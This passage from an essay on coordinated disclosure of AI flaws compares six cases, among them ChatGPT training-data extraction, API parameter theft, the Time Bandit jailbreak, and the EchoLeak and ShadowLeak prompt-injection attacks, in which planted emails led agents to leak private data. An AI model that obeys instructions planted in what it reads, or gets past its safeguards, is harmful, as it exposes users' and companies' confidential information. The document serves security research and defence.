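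The draft of *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) gave OpenAI strong evidence that ChatGPT could reveal its training data. A model can invent a convincing email signature, so a finder has to prove that the text is real. The researchers compared ChatGPT's output with nine terabytes of public web text and recovered more than ten thousand training examples for about $200.

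The weak point was the 30 days between understanding the flaw and reporting it. In early August several other people noticed ChatGPT's odd behaviour but did not realise it was repeating training data. Some of that data was personal, including a real email address and phone number. A short warning on 1 August, with the paper to follow, would have given OpenAI an extra month to protect those people. The blog post describes notifying developers, including the makers of the open models in the study, but does not mention notifying anyone whose details appeared.

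By the time the paper came out, ChatGPT refused the original request, according to 404 Media's *Google researchers attack convinces ChatGPT to reveal its training data*. The researchers had warned that such a block stops one exploit but doesn't fix the vulnerability, because the model has still memorised the text. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) later confirmed this in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, using two new attacks to recover thousands of training examples from popular commercial models.

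### Part of a model's parameters (2024)

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed that answers from an API could reveal the last layer of a model's weights and its width, a rough guide to its overall size. They had known the method since 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial models.

In a blog post with the same title as their paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the team says they notified the affected companies in December. Google changed its API after a 90-day period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March. The first version of the paper is dated 11 March, eight days after OpenAI's change. If the full 90 days had passed by 3 March, the team must have sent its notices by 4 December, about 100 days before publication.

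This was the most careful of the six disclosures. The researchers got OpenAI's permission before attacking its models, checked their results with the company and then deleted the data. They also warned several services that were not vulnerable, in case a variant of the attack worked on them. It probably helped that one of the researchers worked at OpenAI.

At OpenAI's request, the paper leaves out the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the same month, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), who had found the same weakness independently, published an estimate of about 4,096 in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. The omission therefore withheld little more than OpenAI's confirmation of the number.

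OpenAI and Google addressed the flaw by restricting the use of two API options together, which makes the attack more expensive but not impossible. According to notes on the team's code, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, one of the team's tools could attack OpenAI's API before 3 March 2024 but no longer can. Anthropic's API had never offered one of the two options, so it was not vulnerable. The paper also describes slower versions of the attack that need less information from the API. Whether any of them works today depends on what each company still lets users request.

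Finlayson and colleagues thought developers might choose to keep the leak, because customers could use it to detect unannounced changes to a model. Closing it made those changes harder to notice.

### Time Bandit (2025)

David Kuszmar, who later reported Inception, found in November 2024 that he could get past ChatGPT's safeguards by confusing it about the historical period of a conversation. He contacted OpenAI, which referred him to the bounty platform Bugcrowd, according to heise online's *ChatGPT*. OpenAI's rules on Bugcrowd excluded jailbreaks in November 2025. If they also did a year earlier, OpenAI sent him to a program that would not accept his report. He also approached several US authorities. SC Media reports that he turned to CERT/CC's VINCE platform after failing to reach OpenAI directly.

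CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December and published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) exactly 45 days later, in line with its usual policy. Its staff had reproduced the jailbreak several times. In their tests, ChatGPT removed the prompt for violating its usage policies and then answered it anyway. This suggests that one safeguard detected the attack but could not stop the answer, which is more useful for an engineer to know than the text of a harmful reply.

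The fix is poorly documented. CERT/CC writes in its notice that OpenAI has mitigated the vulnerability, but the same notice lists OpenAI's status as "Unknown". OpenAI's statement only thanks the finder and describes the company's general safety efforts. It gives no date and does not explain what changed. CERT/CC reissued the notice on 27 July 2026 with the same wording and no new test result.

Nobody appears to have published a retest of Time Bandit, so it is unclear whether the original version still works. Related jailbreaks still worked after the fix, since CERT/CC listed ChatGPT among the services vulnerable to Inception less than three months later.

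### EchoLeak (2025)

Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, found that an outsider's email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, leak a company's private data without the user clicking on anything. Ravia (2025) says in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that Aim Labs reported several versions of the attack to Microsoft's security response centre.

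Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the timeline in *EchoLeak*. Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft had partly fixed it by April and completed the fix on its own servers in May. Microsoft published its advisory and Aim Labs its research on 11 June. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) gives the same months for the report and the fix. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft knew of no attacks and told customers they did not need to do anything.

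EchoLeak fitted the conventional security process because it exposed confidential data in a named product. It received a CVE identifier, although GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows a dash in place of the affected version. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft gave it a CVSS score of 9.3, which is critical, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, which is below the critical range.

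The fix was slow for a flaw that Microsoft rated critical. It took between 90 and 150 days, depending on the exact dates, so a finder with a strict 90-day limit might have published before the fix was ready. Aim Labs waited, and the lack of known attacks suggests that this was the right decision. But during those months, customers could not judge whether to restrict what Copilot could read.

News reports called EchoLeak a first of its kind. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) more specifically calls it the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent. The broader claim is doubtful, because Willison (2025) had already seen similar leaks in a dozen products.

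Similar flaws also appeared later. In one called ShadowLeak, a malicious email made ChatGPT's research agent send out information from a user's inbox. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the attack succeeded in all of the finders' repeated tests. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored only its own computers could have missed the theft.

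### The jailbreak reported to xAI (2025)

Barton-Cooper sent his report to the address that xAI gives for model issues. He has not described the technique beyond calling it universal. Barton-Cooper and Gleave published their account on 3 August 2026, nine to ten months after the automated reply.

Nobody outside xAI knows whether it read the report, tested the jailbreak or changed anything, so it is unclear whether the jailbreak still works. Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not say whether he sent a reminder or tried a coordinator. They say that, in their experience, getting attention for a finding has required a personal contact on the relevant team. They also cite the D- for risk assessment that xAI received in summer 2026 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades developers' safety practices. That grade covers much more than disclosure, but it is consistent with their account.

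Contacting CERT/CC would have been a practical next step after a month without a reply. CERT/CC had notified X, the company's social media service, about Inception that April, so it already had a contact there. It could also have recorded the date of its notice, as it did with Time Bandit.

### How the six compare

| Flaw | Right channel | Reproducible report | Agreed date | Verified fix | Users told |
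|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection in GPT-3 | Yes | Yes, with several examples | None on record | No fix | Only after others had published |
| ChatGPT's training data | Yes | Yes, checked against public text | 90 days, kept | Original request blocked; other attacks found later | Through the paper |
| Model parameters | Yes, with permission for the test | Yes, and OpenAI confirmed the results | 90 days, with a short overrun | Yes at OpenAI, though only for the original attack | Through the paper |
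| Time Bandit | Only after failed attempts | Yes, and CERT/CC repeated it | CERT/CC's 45 days, kept | No public retest | Through CERT/CC's notice |
| EchoLeak | Yes | Yes, with a working demonstration | Same-day release after the fix | Microsoft's statement only | Through an advisory, after the fix |
| Jailbreak reported to xAI | Yes | Unclear; it included screenshots | None | Not known | Through an essay, nine to ten months later |

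Five of the six finders reached a suitable contact on the first attempt, and at least five sent reproducible evidence. Most of the failures came later, when the developer had to fix the flaw, confirm the fix and tell people about it.

The disclosures of the training-data, model-parameter and EchoLeak vulnerabilities went best. Each vulnerability let an outsider obtain something that the developer or its customers wanted to keep private, so the harm was easy to recognise and the developer had its own reasons to act. Time Bandit and the xAI jailbreak instead gave users answers that might help them hurt someone else.

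Prompt injection is the most useful comparison because it appears on both sides. Preamble's first email was about how well GPT-3 sorted text into categories, and it would have been hard to name a victim. By 2025 the same weakness could expose a company's files, because Copilot could read them and had a way to send data out. Microsoft could not make the model immune to planted instructions, but it could change the product around it. OpenAI and Google also stopped the parameter attack by changing their APIs. Developers can make and test such changes much more easily than they can teach a model to refuse every version of a jailbreak.

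Having a single vendor simplifies disclosure but does not ensure that it goes well. After the EchoLeak report, Microsoft could repair Copilot without waiting for anyone else. The Time Bandit and xAI disclosures went less smoothly, though each also involved only one company. The parameter attack affected at least two companies, and its disclosure went well because each could change its own API independently. Coordination is harder when many developers share a flaw and none has a complete fix, as with the suffix attack of 2023.

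The finders' connections may also explain part of the pattern. Researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities reported the training-data and parameter flaws, and a security company reported EchoLeak. Kuszmar had to work out for himself how to reach the developer. However, Barton-Cooper works in AI safety research and still got no answer. There are too few cases to separate the effect of a finder's standing from the effect of the type of flaw.

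### Rediscovery during the embargo

In three of the six cases, other people independently found all or part of the flaw: Goodside with prompt injection, users who noticed ChatGPT's odd behaviour, and Finlayson and colleagues with the parameter attack. The six flaws stayed private for a total of about 31 months. This total counts from discovery, or from the report in xAI's case, and assumes the middle of the month where the exact day is unknown. That is roughly one rediscovery for every ten months a flaw stayed private, or 10% a month.

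This matches the illustrative rate in the section on coordinating several developers, but the match may be luck. If rediscoveries happen at random, three in 31 months are consistent with a monthly rate of anywhere from about 2% to 28%, at 95% confidence. The true rate could also be higher than the observed one, because an attacker who found one of the flaws would have had no reason to announce it.

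### Why these cases are a selected sample

All six cases are public because someone chose to publish them. Bounty confidentiality terms may keep some of the best disclosures secret. Longpre says in MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* that some people also keep flaws secret because they fear a ban or prosecution. Pliny's withheld jailbreak has no notice date. The Fable 5 bypass became widely known only because a government took the model offline.

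The sample also favours well-documented cases. Researchers who write papers have reason to describe their disclosure carefully, or to leave it out if they behaved badly. Most of the dates come from the finders, and only Time Bandit has a notice date recorded by a neutral body. The six cases therefore can't show how often disclosure succeeds or how long a typical fix takes.
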